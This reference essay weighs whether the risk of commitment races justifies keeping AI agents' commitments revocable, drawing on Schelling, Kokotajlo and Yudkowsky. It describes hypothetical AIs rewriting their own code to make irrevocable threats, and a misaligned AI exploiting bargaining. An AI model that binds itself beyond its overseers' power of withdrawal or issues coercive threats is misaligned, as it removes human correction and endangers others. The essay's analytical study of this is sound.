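# Do commitment races justify keeping AI agents' commitments revocable?

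## Commitments, threats and the game of Chicken

In a commitment race, several agents each gain by binding themselves to a course of action before they learn what the others will do. The idea grew out of bargaining theory, where the side that commits first can often force the other to give way. But if both sides hurry, they may commit to incompatible demands, and then neither can back down. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI agents might end up in this position. One possible remedy is a revocability mandate, a rule by a developer, a platform or a government that AI agents may make only commitments that somebody can later withdraw.

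### How tying one's hands can pay

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises an agent's own later options, so that it will act in a stated way. The benefit is not obvious, since an agent can always ignore options it does not want. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), using the sale of a house as an example.

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 or even slightly less. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. Each also knows that the other would compromise rather than lose the deal, so these facts alone don't determine the price. Now the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the buyer would then spend $22,000 on a house worth $20,000. The buyer would therefore walk away rather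 than pay more than $16,000, and can prove it by showing the seller the bet, so the seller agrees to $16,000.

The bet only made some of the buyer's options worse. It worked because the seller's choice depends on what the seller expects the buyer to do, and the bet changed the facts on which that expectation was based. Schelling concluded that bargaining strength can come from "the power to bind oneself", and that money, intelligence and skill in debate are sometimes handicaps.

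The seller has to know about the bet. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to believe that the agent will carry it out. The definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is nearly the same, but it requires only that others believe this, so a successful bluff would count.

Few people can find someone to take a bet like the buyer's, so real bargainers use other devices. Schelling (1980) describes several in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A driver can go too fast to stop and so be unable to yield. Someone with a legal claim can pass it to an insurance company, which has its own reasons to fight because it has a reputation to protect. In an example from the earlier essay, union officials can stir up their members until any official who accepted less than $2 would lose the job.

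### Threats and warnings

An ordinary commitment fixes what an agent will do, while a threat, as Schelling put it, fixes how the agent will respond to what somebody else does. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes threats from warnings. When a speaker says they will do X unless the listener does Y, Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. Schelling had already drawn much the same distinction. In his example, a landowner who says he will call the police unless a trespasser leaves is giving a warning, since he would be happy to make the call, but a landowner who says he will shoot is making a threat.

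A threat needs a commitment behind it because carrying it out after it has failed helps nobody, including the threatener. The listener therefore has reason to doubt it unless the threatener has arranged to have no choice. Schelling observed that the more certain the threatener is to follow through, the less likely it is that they will have to. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* reject the common claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than its maker. Schelling's example was a driver who threatens to smash an old car with a new one. The damage to the new car would be more expensive, but the threat can still work if the other driver believes it.

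Parfit also imagined two people who give themselves opposite dispositions. They share a desert island, neither can deceive the other, and at first each always does what is best for himself. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and makes the other work as his slave by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats, and letting the bomb's owner see the change. Threats are now pointless, so the slavery ends. One day the owner forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb unless the former slave gives him a coconut. The former slave refuses, the owner carries out the threat, and both die.

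Parfit concluded that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to ignore that particular threat. The first judgment evaluates the choice ex ante, before the relevant facts are known, and the second evaluates it ex post, after they are known. Ex post, both islanders would have welcomed a way out. But if the owner of the bomb had known all along that the slave would give in whenever the danger became real, the threats would never have stopped. Any right to withdraw helps when things have gone wrong, but it also changes what others do beforehand, because they can foresee it.

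### Chicken

Two drivers, Ada and Ben, head straight for each other on a narrow road. Each can swerve or dare (keep going). Chicken is any two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way and both lose most if neither does. The table below shows simple example payoffs, with Ada's first in each cell and Ben's second.

| | Ben swerves | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
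| **Ada dares** | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If Ben swerves, Ada gets 10 by daring and 0 by swerving. If Ben dares, she loses 100 by daring and only 10 by swerving. Her best response, meaning the choice that serves her best given what Ben will do, therefore depends on something she has to guess. If Ben dares with probability *p*, daring is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, to Ada on average, and swerving is worth −10*p*. Daring is better only when *p* is below 0.1, so she should swerve if there is more than a one-in-ten chance that Ben dares.

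Now suppose Ada pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of Ben. He knows she can no longer swerve. Only the bottom row of the table is left, where Ben chooses between −10 and −100, so he swerves and Ada gets her 10. Schelling compared moves like this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that one party to an accident may still have been able to prevent it when the other no longer could. A commitment like Ada's leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent the crash.

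Throwing out the steering wheel works only if Ben sees Ada do it while he still has his own. If it is dark and each driver throws out the wheel without seeing the other do it, both lose 100, although the same move would have won against a driver who was watching. Schelling's version was a house sale negotiated by post, in a society where an offer sworn with "cross my heart" is final once signed. The buyer swears to $16,000, the seller swears to $19,000, their letters cross, and there is no sale. The buyer and seller miss a bargain, whereas the drivers get the worst outcome in the game.

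Whether Ada should throw out her wheel depends on the chance *q* that Ben has already thrown out his. Assume that if Ben still has his wheel, he will see hers go and swerve, and that if neither throws anything, both will swerve. Throwing out the wheel is then worth 10 − 110*q* to Ada, while keeping it and swerving is worth −10*q*. Throwing it out is better if *q* is below one in ten, the same threshold as before, so a driver who thinks the other is slow or cautious has good reason to hurry.

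Ada also has a reason not to look. Once she has seen Ben's steering wheel on the road, her best choice is to swerve, so she would have done better to commit first, with Ben knowing that no message could reach her. Schelling noticed this advantage in bargaining by letter. It gives each side an incentive to commit before finding out what the other has done, even though finding out would prevent the crash. People who recognise the risk that both sides will commit may hold back, but with these payoffs the risk has to reach ten percent before it deters anyone.

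### Ways of taking a commitment back

A revocable commitment is one that the agent, or someone else, can withdraw later. Schelling saw that both sides would gain from undoing a commitment after a threat has failed, or after two bargainers have committed themselves to incompatible positions. They may still quarrel over how to undo it, since different ways of doing so lead to different outcomes. He also saw that any loophole visible to the other side beforehand makes a threat less credible, to a degree that depends on the loophole.

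A commitment has almost no effect if the player who made it can freely withdraw it. If Ada's wheel hangs outside the window on a string and she can pull it back in whenever she likes, Ben has no more reason to swerve than he had before. Such commitments can still matter a little in some games. Schelling noted that when players can always escape their commitments by agreeing on something else, the commitments still determine what happens if they fail to agree.

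A commitment is stronger if withdrawing it has a cost. *Commitment Tactics* (Muthoo 2009) treats this as the normal case in bargaining and calls such commitments partial. Their strength depends on the revoking cost, which is what an agent loses by backing down from a stated demand. Had the house buyer bet $1,000 instead of $5,000, the buyer would still have been willing to pay up to $19,000. In Chicken, suppose Ada must pay a bystander some amount *c* if she swerves. If Ben dares, swerving now leaves her with −10 − *c*. If *c* is more than 90, that is worse than the crash, and she is as committed as if she had no wheel. With a moderate cost, such as 40, she would still swerve if she knew that Ben was going to dare, but she will now keep going as long as she puts the chance of that below one half, where her limit used to be one in ten.

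A rule could also set a fixed period before a commitment binds. Suppose Ada announces that she will throw out her steering wheel in ten seconds. She may change her mind until then, but afterwards her commitment is as binding as any other. If Ben has announced the same thing, they have ten seconds to notice. This prevents them from both committing by accident, provided that each can see the other's announcement. It does not settle who should cancel. Each would prefer the other to do it, so they are playing Chicken again until the time runs out.

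In all these forms the agent itself decides whether to withdraw. A human overseer, such as the person or company for whom an AI agent acts, could decide instead. An agent that cannot change its own instructions may bargain very firmly. One of Schelling's buyers is an agent whose board of directors has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The position is firm because the board is out of reach. If the other side can reach whoever has the power of release, it will bargain with them instead. Schelling made this point about the bet on the house. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party would collect nothing.

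Who should be able to release an agent from a commitment depends on the kind of commitment. The other party to a bargain can release the agent from a promise, but a threat works only if that party can't cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often misjudge who can release them from a promise in chats with several participants. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and models that reason at length before they answer, dropped promises on anyone's direct word. Nearly all of them obeyed a bystander who declared a promise back in force. An explicit rule about who may release a promise corrected the models' deference to the wrong people. Without such a rule, anyone in the conversation might be able to use a right of withdrawal meant for an overseer.

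### One agent or all of them

The effect of a mandate depends greatly on whether it covers one agent or every agent. Schelling imagined a society in which only some people belong to the cult that treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Members can make final offers, but when an outsider names a price, everybody knows it is only bargaining. If one developer makes its agents' commitments revocable and others do not, its agents are in the outsider's position. In Chicken, this is like welding on Ben's steering wheel but not Ada's. She throws hers out, he swerves, and she gets 10 while he gets −10. A cautious developer might accept that loss because Ben at least avoids the crash.

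If both steering wheels are welded on, neither driver can win by committing first, so there is no race to commit. The drivers still play the ordinary game, which carries some risk. Suppose each goes straight one time in ten, the rate at which neither can do better by changing. They then crash in one game out of a hundred, and each loses 1 on average.

Requiring all AI agents to keep their commitments revocable would also prevent helpful binding commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system that has bound itself to erase any private information it receives is easier to trust, but the same ability makes extortion possible and can rule out recourse when the stakes are high.

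Whether the danger of commitment races justifies a rule that keeps AI agents' commitments revocable depends on whom the rule would bind and what form of withdrawal it would require. Making withdrawal easy enough to prevent every deadlock may also leave agents unable to deter threats or make credible promises.

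## Two AIs with different ideas of bullying: the argument in full

In the main example of *The Commitment Races problem*, two advanced AIs think for a little while about game theory. Each realises that others may try to bully it, so it rewrites its own program to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but the two have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, each takes the other for a bully, and they fight an all-out war that neither can stop.

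The two definitions come from bargaining theory. The Nash solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the division that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. One AI considers anyone who demands more than the Nash solution would give them a bully, and the other applies the same test using the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

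Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but a simple example shows how the clash could arise. Suppose a Nash AI and a Kalai AI, named after the definitions they use, have to share 100 hours of computing time, and neither gets any unless they agree. The Nash AI can use at most 50 hours, while the Kalai AI could use all 100. The product of their gains is largest if each gets 50 hours (50 × 50 = 2,500), so the Nash AI considers that split reasonable. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the Nash AI 33⅓ hours and the Kalai AI 66⅔, because each then gets two thirds of the most it could use. When they meet, the Nash AI asks for 50 hours and the Kalai AI asks for 66⅔, which adds up to 116⅔, and each has bound itself to punish the other's demand. Many ways of dividing the 100 hours would leave both better off than a war, but neither can now accept less than it asked for.

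The same two principles don't always lead to war. If the AI that can use only 50 hours believed in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it would ask for 33⅓ hours and the other would ask for 50, leaving some hours unclaimed. Whether they clash therefore depends on which AI holds which principle, and an AI that binds itself years before the meeting can't know that in advance. Good intentions don't help much either. Both commitments in the example are defensive, and Kokotajlo noted in a later comment that agents have a reason to commit early whether they want to exploit others or only to protect themselves.

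### Bullies and cowards

The argument is about "consequentialist" agents, which Kokotajlo defines as agents that choose their actions entirely by their expected consequences, and so don't care how their present options came about. If somebody has maliciously ensured that refusing a demand will have bad consequences, such an agent considers those consequences but not the malice. Kokotajlo wanted to exclude a looser usage in which everyone is a consequentialist, because even obeying the moral law is a consequence of something one does. He admits that his definition is still fuzzy.

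Kokotajlo calls consequentialist agents bullies because they will happily threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, so a credible threat usually works on them. Concern for reputation can restrain both tendencies. A child who hands over lunch money today may face the same demand every day, so even a consequentialist child might refuse. But Kokotajlo expects this restraint to fail when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little.

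He also appealed to the folk theorem, a result about games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Roughly, it says that players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones, if each expects to be punished for departing from them. When a reader asked how this helps the agent that commits first, Kokotajlo said he hadn't meant that the theorem proves anything. He meant that if both players believe from the start that one of them will forever punish any departure from its favourite arrangement, that player will get the arrangement. An early, credible commitment is one way to create that belief.

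Once the two AIs have rewritten their programs, they no longer fit the definition of a consequentialist, because they decide whether to fight based on whether somebody has bullied them, which is a fact about the past. A coward that expects to meet other cowards has a good reason to turn itself into an agent that never gives in. But if it meets another agent that has done the same, neither will give in, and they may fight.

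### First in the order of learning

Kokotajlo considers clock time only a helpful metaphor for the race. Each agent learns about the others in its own order and makes choices along the way, and a consequentialist yields to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. The outcome depends on whether an agent commits before learning of the other's commitment, and whether the other learns of that agent's commitment before choosing.

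Suppose AI X examines AI Y's program on Monday and works out that Y will commit on Friday to demanding 60 of the 100 hours. If X is a coward, it settles for 40 at once, and Y wins the race despite acting four days later. But two AIs can commit a year apart and still deadlock if neither knew what the other had done or was going to do.

Knowing more can therefore help or hurt an agent. One commenter on the post objected that the race is one of knowledge and understanding, which the more powerful agent will usually win. Kokotajlo agreed in part, but pointed out that an ignorant agent can commit to war unless others accept a plan that suits it. A better-informed coward that foresees this will go along with the plan. An agent that understands the danger therefore has a reason not to think too hard about others, since predicting what they will do is also a way of learning about them.

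Kokotajlo thought the pressure to commit early was greatest in acausal bargaining, in which agents that may never communicate act on predictions of what the others would do. Because the others are in effect watching an agent think, it can't bluff, and it gains by committing before it thinks further. Such agents also have a strong incentive to become updateless, meaning that they follow the policy that looked best from their starting beliefs even after learning more. Kokotajlo compared this to making many commitments at once.

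### Two drivers who are each 92 percent sure

Suppose neither driver in the Chicken table above can see what the other is doing. With those payoffs, Ada does better by daring only if she thinks the chance that Ben will swerve is above 0.9.

Now suppose both drivers think there is a 0.92 chance that the other will swerve. Each expects to get 1.2 by daring and −0.8 by swerving, so both dare, and both lose 100. If they had put the chance at 0.88, daring would have been worth −3.2 and swerving −1.2, so both would have swerved. The drivers who crashed calculated correctly but slightly overestimated the chance that the other would swerve.

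How often this would happen depends on where the beliefs come from. If 92 percent of drivers do swerve, then daring gives the better result on average, and two daring drivers meet in fewer than one encounter in 150. The danger is much greater if agents make the same mistake. A developer might release thousands of copies of an agent, each of which believes that 92 percent of the others will swerve and doesn't realise that it is dealing with copies of itself. Every copy would then dare, and every meeting between two of them would end in a crash.

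The size of the loss matters too. If a crash meant losing 1,000 instead of 100, each driver would have to be more than 99 percent sure that the other would swerve before daring made sense. Kokotajlo's case for worrying rests largely on how high the stakes could be, but high stakes also give agents that calculate this way more reason to hold back.

### Six premises

The argument that runs from these dangers to a revocability mandate has six premises.

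1. Against agents that best-respond, committing first pays.
2. So agents want to commit before they learn about others.
3. Some will therefore make incompatible commitments.
4. Because these commitments bind, the agents cannot escape once they see the clash.
5. A power to withdraw would end such clashes and weaken the motive to race.
6. A rule requiring that power can be enforced and costs less than it saves.

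If all six premises are true, AI agents' commitments should stay revocable. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues for premises 1 to 4. Premises 5 and 6 are additions to his argument. He proposed no mandate and asked only that people put much more thought into preventing disastrous commitments. He called his claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. In September 2020 he added that the problem was one of the most important things to be thinking about, but he left in the post's ending, which says he isn't certain the problem is big.

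Schelling had already described most of what premises 1 to 4 need, including the crossed letters that leave both sides stuck. He also warned that every ordinary commitment tactic, from stirring up union members to cultivating public opinion, risks demanding more than the other side can concede. Kokotajlo's contribution was to apply this to agents that can rewrite themselves and may learn about one another by prediction as well as observation.

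Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2 alone, because agents in a hurry could all demand exactly half, or could all be cautious. The agents must also differ in their ideas of fairness, like the Nash AI and the Kalai AI, or be overconfident, like the two drivers. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) gives a reason to expect this kind of trouble: an AI that commits early may not have thought of some attitudes to fairness that other bargainers could hold.

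If nobody can withdraw a commitment, premise 4 is true of it almost by definition. We don't yet know whether AIs will be able to make such commitments. Kokotajlo thinks it will be easy, because an AI can just alter its code. But an AI that can alter its code to bind itself might also be able to change it back, so to make a binding commitment it would also have to remove that ability.

A reader commenting on the post came closest to premise 5, suggesting that an AI could commit to punishing bullies but make an exception if it had overlooked something important. An AI that had never thought of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could then withhold punishment if it discovered that a reasonable agent believed in it. Kokotajlo thought this was pretty good and close to what he favoured, but he worried that such schemes might have undiscovered flaws and that AIs under pressure to commit early might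 not adopt them. He told another commenter that choosing the right exceptions takes a long time. An agent that is still choosing them, he said, may realise that some others will threaten it whatever it does, and a cowardly agent would then make an exception for them.

The post also contains two anecdotes about people who were lucky that they couldn't commit. When a friend of Kokotajlo's was a toddler, she would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Kokotajlo asks the reader to imagine how badly things would have gone if she had been physically able to make any threat credible. The other anecdote is about Kokotajlo himself. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he was later glad that he hadn't really been able to bind himself. Asked why, he said that all the versions of updatelessness he knew of would probably have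 led to some disastrous behaviour, though he had no clear example.

Both stories are about irrevocable commitments, but neither involves a race. The toddler and the younger Kokotajlo didn't understand enough to choose well, and binding themselves would have been a mistake even if nobody else was trying to commit first. So there may be a case for keeping immature AI agents' commitments revocable that doesn't depend on premises 1 to 3.

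### Would capable agents really do this?

Kokotajlo argues that an AI might make this disastrous commitment instead of a better one, even though a human reader can see the disaster coming. An agent under pressure to commit early may not be very capable yet, at least not in all the relevant ways. It has to balance the motive to commit against the motive to learn more, and the motive to commit leads it to act much sooner than would otherwise be best. Even if young AIs are wiser than people, they could still make mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

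He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both would do better if they kept passing for a while, but each fears that the other will take the money on the next turn, so in theory the first player takes it immediately. Similarly, agents would collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others.

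One commenter thought that this leaves out how much an agent gives up by making a real commitment. People can break an oath if they accept some damage to their reputation, yet they are still reluctant to swear one. An agent that could bind itself permanently should be far more reluctant, because it might later need the options it gave up. Kokotajlo answered that he had accounted for this. He claims that agents will commit earlier than they would all choose to if they could coordinate. They could do so and still hesitate a good deal, and committing slightly too early may do no harm. For premise 3 to matter in practice, agents have to commit so early that they still misjudge one another badly, which Kokotajlo doesn't establish in this reply. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further than the commenter and denied that sensible agents would race at all.

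Another version of the objection is that an AI that falls for "commit now before the others do" would also fall for many other silly arguments for acting before it's too late, and so would be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo says this would be nice, but nobody should count on it. He suggests looking for other arguments of the same form that might mislead AIs. The objection seems weak for mechanical reasoners of the kind he describes, because the argument for committing first isn't obviously silly. Committing first does win against an opponent who watches and then best-responds.

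The more serious objection is that threats, submission to threats and costly fights are rather rare in human society today. Kokotajlo has several replies. Devastating commitments should be much easier for AIs. Even the fictional Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, devotes his life to revenge only after his father is murdered, whereas an AI could just change its code. AIs should also find it easier to convince others that they are committed. Some AI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than any human. Reputation may restrain them less, partly because their threats can do more damage, and partly because they may not believe that they live among other powerful agents who will take advantage of weakness. And people do make brutal threats and fight ruinous wars, especially under anarchy. Kokotajlo wants AIs to do this less often than people do.

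If threats are rare among people partly because people can seldom bind themselves, then requiring AI agents to keep their commitments revocable would make their situation more like ours, which counts in favour of premise 5. But the requirement would not remove other differences Kokotajlo lists, such as that AIs may be hard to retaliate against or may not care about their reputation.

### Refusing to look

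A commenter on the post concluded that agents could protect themselves from others' commitments by refusing to learn about them, since a commitment works only on somebody who knows about it. In Chicken, if Ada wore a blindfold, Ben would have no reason to throw out his steering wheel, because she wouldn't see him do it. If both wore blindfolds, both would keep their wheels. They could also add a laser scanner that beeps if the other car swerves, which would restore the original game of Chicken without the incentive to remove the wheels.

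Kokotajlo replied that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold. The scanner lets Ada react to Ben, and if Ben can't react to her, she has to give way. The best equipment therefore depends on what each driver expects the other to bring. If both expect the other to have a scanner, both may leave their own at home and crash. The commenter objected that a blindfold doesn't stop a driver from swerving, and only makes the driver act on prior beliefs. The commenter also argued that going without a scanner helps Ada only if Ben knows she has none, which again requires communication, and that agents that interact only by predicting each other can refuse to predict.

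Kokotajlo's answer to this is persuasive. When an agent refuses to look, the other agent can still see it, so refusing is much like making a commitment. The agent binds itself to act on its prior beliefs, in the hope that the other will notice and adapt. If Ada is blindfolded and 92 percent sure that Ben will swerve, she will dare. Ben should swerve if he can see the blindfold and knows what she believes, so the drivers now have a reason to race to put on blindfolds instead of racing to throw out their steering wheels. If Ben has also put on a blindfold for the same reason as Ada, they crash.

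Schelling observed that a racketeer can't sell protection to customers he never finds at home, and that kidnappers can't expect a ransom if they can't reach the victim's family. He even suggested, while admitting that it was perhaps impractical, that a law could require the immediate confinement of a kidnapped person's friends and relatives. But he noticed that people have to make themselves unavailable before the other side commits to the threat, and that being away only when the message arrives doesn't help.

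Economists have also found that small obstacles to observation can destroy the advantage of moving first. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) showed that the first player's advantage disappears if the second player sees the first player's move with slight noise. The intuition is that a second player who is confident about what the first will do treats any surprising observation as an error, so the first gains nothing by doing something different. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) has a similar result for many standard games in which the second player must pay a small cost to observe the first. A second player who already knows what to expect won't pay to look, so the first can't influence them by changing its move.

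These results count against premise 1, but they depend on strict assumptions about rationality. If players sometimes make mistakes, the second player can't be sure what the first has done, and it may be worth paying to find out. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that committing first regains its value under solution concepts that allow for such mistakes. The results against premise 1 also wouldn't apply to AI agents that could read one another's programs perfectly and at no cost.

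Two overconfident agents can still crash even where committing visibly has no value, as the drivers with estimates of 0.92 did. A right to withdraw would not save them if both had refused to look, because neither would learn that it had a reason to withdraw.

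## A demand for six dollars out of ten: the reply that sensible agents would not race

Yudkowsky answered Kokotajlo with an example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose Yudkowsky is proposing how to split $10 and thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player announces they will reject anything below $6. Yudkowsky would offer $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and otherwise offer less and let the deal fail. The other player would get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to ask for $5.

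The first premise of the race argument was that committing first benefits a player whose opponent best-responds. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that sensible agents would best-respond to a demand for $6 out of $10. Once the other player is committed to the demand, the best response is to accept and keep $4. Yudkowsky's agent sometimes refuses, giving up the $4, so that nobody can profit by making the demand. Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because the agent's answer depends only on the size of the demand.

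### The rule and its price

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) applies the same reasoning to the player who receives an offer. If that player rejected everything below $5, two agents whose ideas of a fair share differed by one cent would both get nothing. If the player accepted everything, proposers would offer very little. Yudkowsky suggests accepting any offer that is fair or better, and accepting an unfair demand for *d* dollars with a probability just under 5/*d*.

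| Demand | Chance of a deal (just under) | Demander's average | Other player's average | Deals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | just under $5 | $3.33 | 17% |
| $7 | 71% | just under $5 | $2.14 | 29% |
| $8 | 62.5% | just under $5 | $1.25 | 37.5% |
| $9 | 56% | just under $5 | $0.56 | 44% |

His exact formula raises 5/*d* to the power 1.01, which makes larger demands slightly less profitable. The demander averages about $4.99 by asking for $6 and $4.97 by asking for $9.

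When somebody makes a greedy demand anyway, a player who follows the rule earns less on average than one who gives in. Against a demand for $9, the rule brings an average of 56 cents, compared with $1 for giving in. Some waste may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky developed the idea after Stuart Armstrong, another researcher, proved that no bargaining solution can always avoid waste without giving anyone a reason to lie about what they want.

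The rule would have helped the Nash AI and the Kalai AI. If the Kalai AI demands 66⅔ of the 100 hours and the Nash AI considers 50 fair, the Nash AI should accept with probability just under three quarters. They would then fail to reach a deal about one time in four, whereas their original commitments made failure certain.

Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, extends the rule to other games, including Chicken. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, Ben has thrown out his steering wheel, and Ada thinks the fair result is for both to swerve and get 0. If she swerves slightly less than 91 percent of the time, Ben's average payoff falls just below 0, so he would have done better to keep his wheel. But Ada loses about 18 on average, compared with 10 if she always swerved.

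People in experiments refuse greedy demands more often than the rule requires. In results Yudkowsky cites, they accepted offers of $4 79 percent of the time and offers of $3 only 45 percent of the time. A proposer therefore averaged $4.80 by offering half, $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3. But people who did well on a test of careful thinking were easier to exploit. They accepted $4 offers 92 percent of the time, so offering them $4 earned a proposer $5.52 on average.

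Yudkowsky's rule also leaves a very small margin for error. In his example, most agents accept an offer of $3 with 70 percent probability, so a proposer who offers it averages $4.90. If more than one agent in 14 is a "dove" that accepts it 90 percent of the time, the proposer averages more than $5. With his own formula the margin is smaller still. If just one agent in a hundred always gave in, a demander who couldn't tell which agents those were would average more than $5 by demanding $6 from everyone. Agents can protect themselves by refusing more often, but they then lose more deals with people who honestly disagree about what is fair.

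### Stones with threats written on them

A demander might try to get around the rule by becoming something that no longer responds to incentives. Yudkowsky imagines a robot whose code rejects every offer below $9. If he believed somebody had designed it that way, he would offer it $9 no more than 55 percent of the time. If he always paid, any agent that could modify itself would have a reason to become such a robot. But he would accept an "unfair" amount of grain from a field, because the field isn't trying to get anything out of him.

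Samin recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player who makes that threat. A reader objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car will swerve, which gives agents a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Another reader thought companies already do something similar when they make customer service staff turn complaints away and give them no authority to discuss terms. Samin replied that sophisticated agents swerve for natural boulders, but not for boulders that somebody made so that others would swerve, whether or not the maker had that particular agent in mind.

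I think this is the right answer if the agent can tell where the boulder came from. In practice it may have to guess, and then it will sometimes give in to a disguised threat and sometimes crash into an obstacle that nobody put there to influence it.

### Why should the other side adapt?

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls Yudkowsky's approach the Fair Policy and argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all agents capable of entering high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the other side chooses its policy by best-responding to it. The second condition is hard for Yudkowsky to rely on, because an agent that follows the Fair Policy itself refuses to best-respond so that others can't exploit it, and a greedy agent may refuse for the same reason.

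Suppose a demander believes that 90 percent of the agents it will meet give in to any demand that is already fixed, and that the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule. It then expects to get about $8.60 on average by committing to demand $9. If the belief is wrong and everyone follows the rule, the demander gets just under $5 on average and 44 percent of its deals fail. The rule can deter only demanders that foresee it, so it doesn't stop this one from making a commitment that is reasonable given its belief, even though it later regrets it.

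One might expect all very capable agents to arrive at the same policy, as they would in arithmetic. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt this:

- Agents may have to make important bargaining decisions before they are extremely capable, especially if they are racing.
- Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.
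- The best way to bargain depends on whom one expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and that extreme demands will be uncommon because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than extreme ones. But he argues that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't justify confidence that agents will avoid such conflict.

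The researcher Martín Soto made a related objection in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. Yudkowsky's agent punishes others for departing from its idea of fairness, but they can also punish it for departing from theirs. Say Ben thinks that $6 for him and $4 for Ada is fair. When Ada proposes an even split, he can accept it with a probability just under 4/5, so that she averages slightly less than the $4 he thinks she deserves. Ada can use the same method against Ben, and if either of them best-responds to the other, that person will adopt the other's idea of fairness.

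Yudkowsky replied that superintelligences wouldn't play a game in which the more sophisticated reasoner gets $9. He expects them to bargain in a way that gives neither side a reason to try to outsmart the other. If an opponent insisted on playing that game, he would refuse every offer below $9, and the opponent could do nothing about it.

Soto accepted that a superintelligence could follow such a policy and asked why most would. The principle that cleverness shouldn't be rewarded is itself an idea of fairness that other agents may not share. A young superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and best-responding, in which case it would want to be stubborn. Yudkowsky can say that a stubborn opponent only hurts itself, but the agent that turns down the remaining $1 loses something too. The exchange left Soto's question open because Yudkowsky described how sensible agents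 could behave but didn't show that agents with different starting beliefs would all come to behave that way.

Yudkowsky also appealed to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. He had developed a new decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would have to betray one another. He suggested being equally suspicious of the claim that rational agents would race to commit. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as DiGiovanni points out, players in a prisoner's dilemma can agree on an outcome they both want and then look for a way to reach it, whereas players in the ultimatum game disagree about which outcome to aim for.

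### Counteroffers that get worse for both

Refusing at random is a crude way to discourage greed because it sometimes destroys the whole deal. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, had earlier suggested a gentler rule, under which an agent may accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the bargain the agent considers fair.

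In his example, failing to cooperate gives each side 8, and you think 12 each is fair. The other side honestly thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. If you accept that, you give everyone a reason to develop self-serving ideas of fairness. You could instead settle for 10 while the other side gets 11. You both do better than with no agreement, and the other side gains nothing by insisting on its own idea of fairness, since it would have got 12 by accepting yours.

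To reach a compromise like this, each side prepares a series of offers. Yours might begin at 100 for each of you, then move to 98 for you and 99 for them, then 96 for you and 98 for them. The other side works down from its own idea of fairness, and the two series should meet unless either side's idea is very skewed. Yudkowsky added that you have to consider the other side's alternatives. Offering a customer half as much at a lower price doesn't penalize them if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

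Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. In the example, you would get 11 and the other side 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Commenters pointed out that your idea of fairness would then determine only the other side's share, so you could threaten to reduce that share without losing anything yourself. Yudkowsky's version prevents this by making both sides lose a little when they disagree.

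DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure avoids conflict without rewarding greed if both sides agree to use it, but one side may refuse. In his example, a well-intentioned AI called Friendly faces a misaligned AI called Clippy, which opts out. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down in an ordinary confrontation, and doesn't much mind a fight. It also realises that if it agrees to the procedure, Friendly will no longer fear a damaging conflict and may demand more than it otherwise would.

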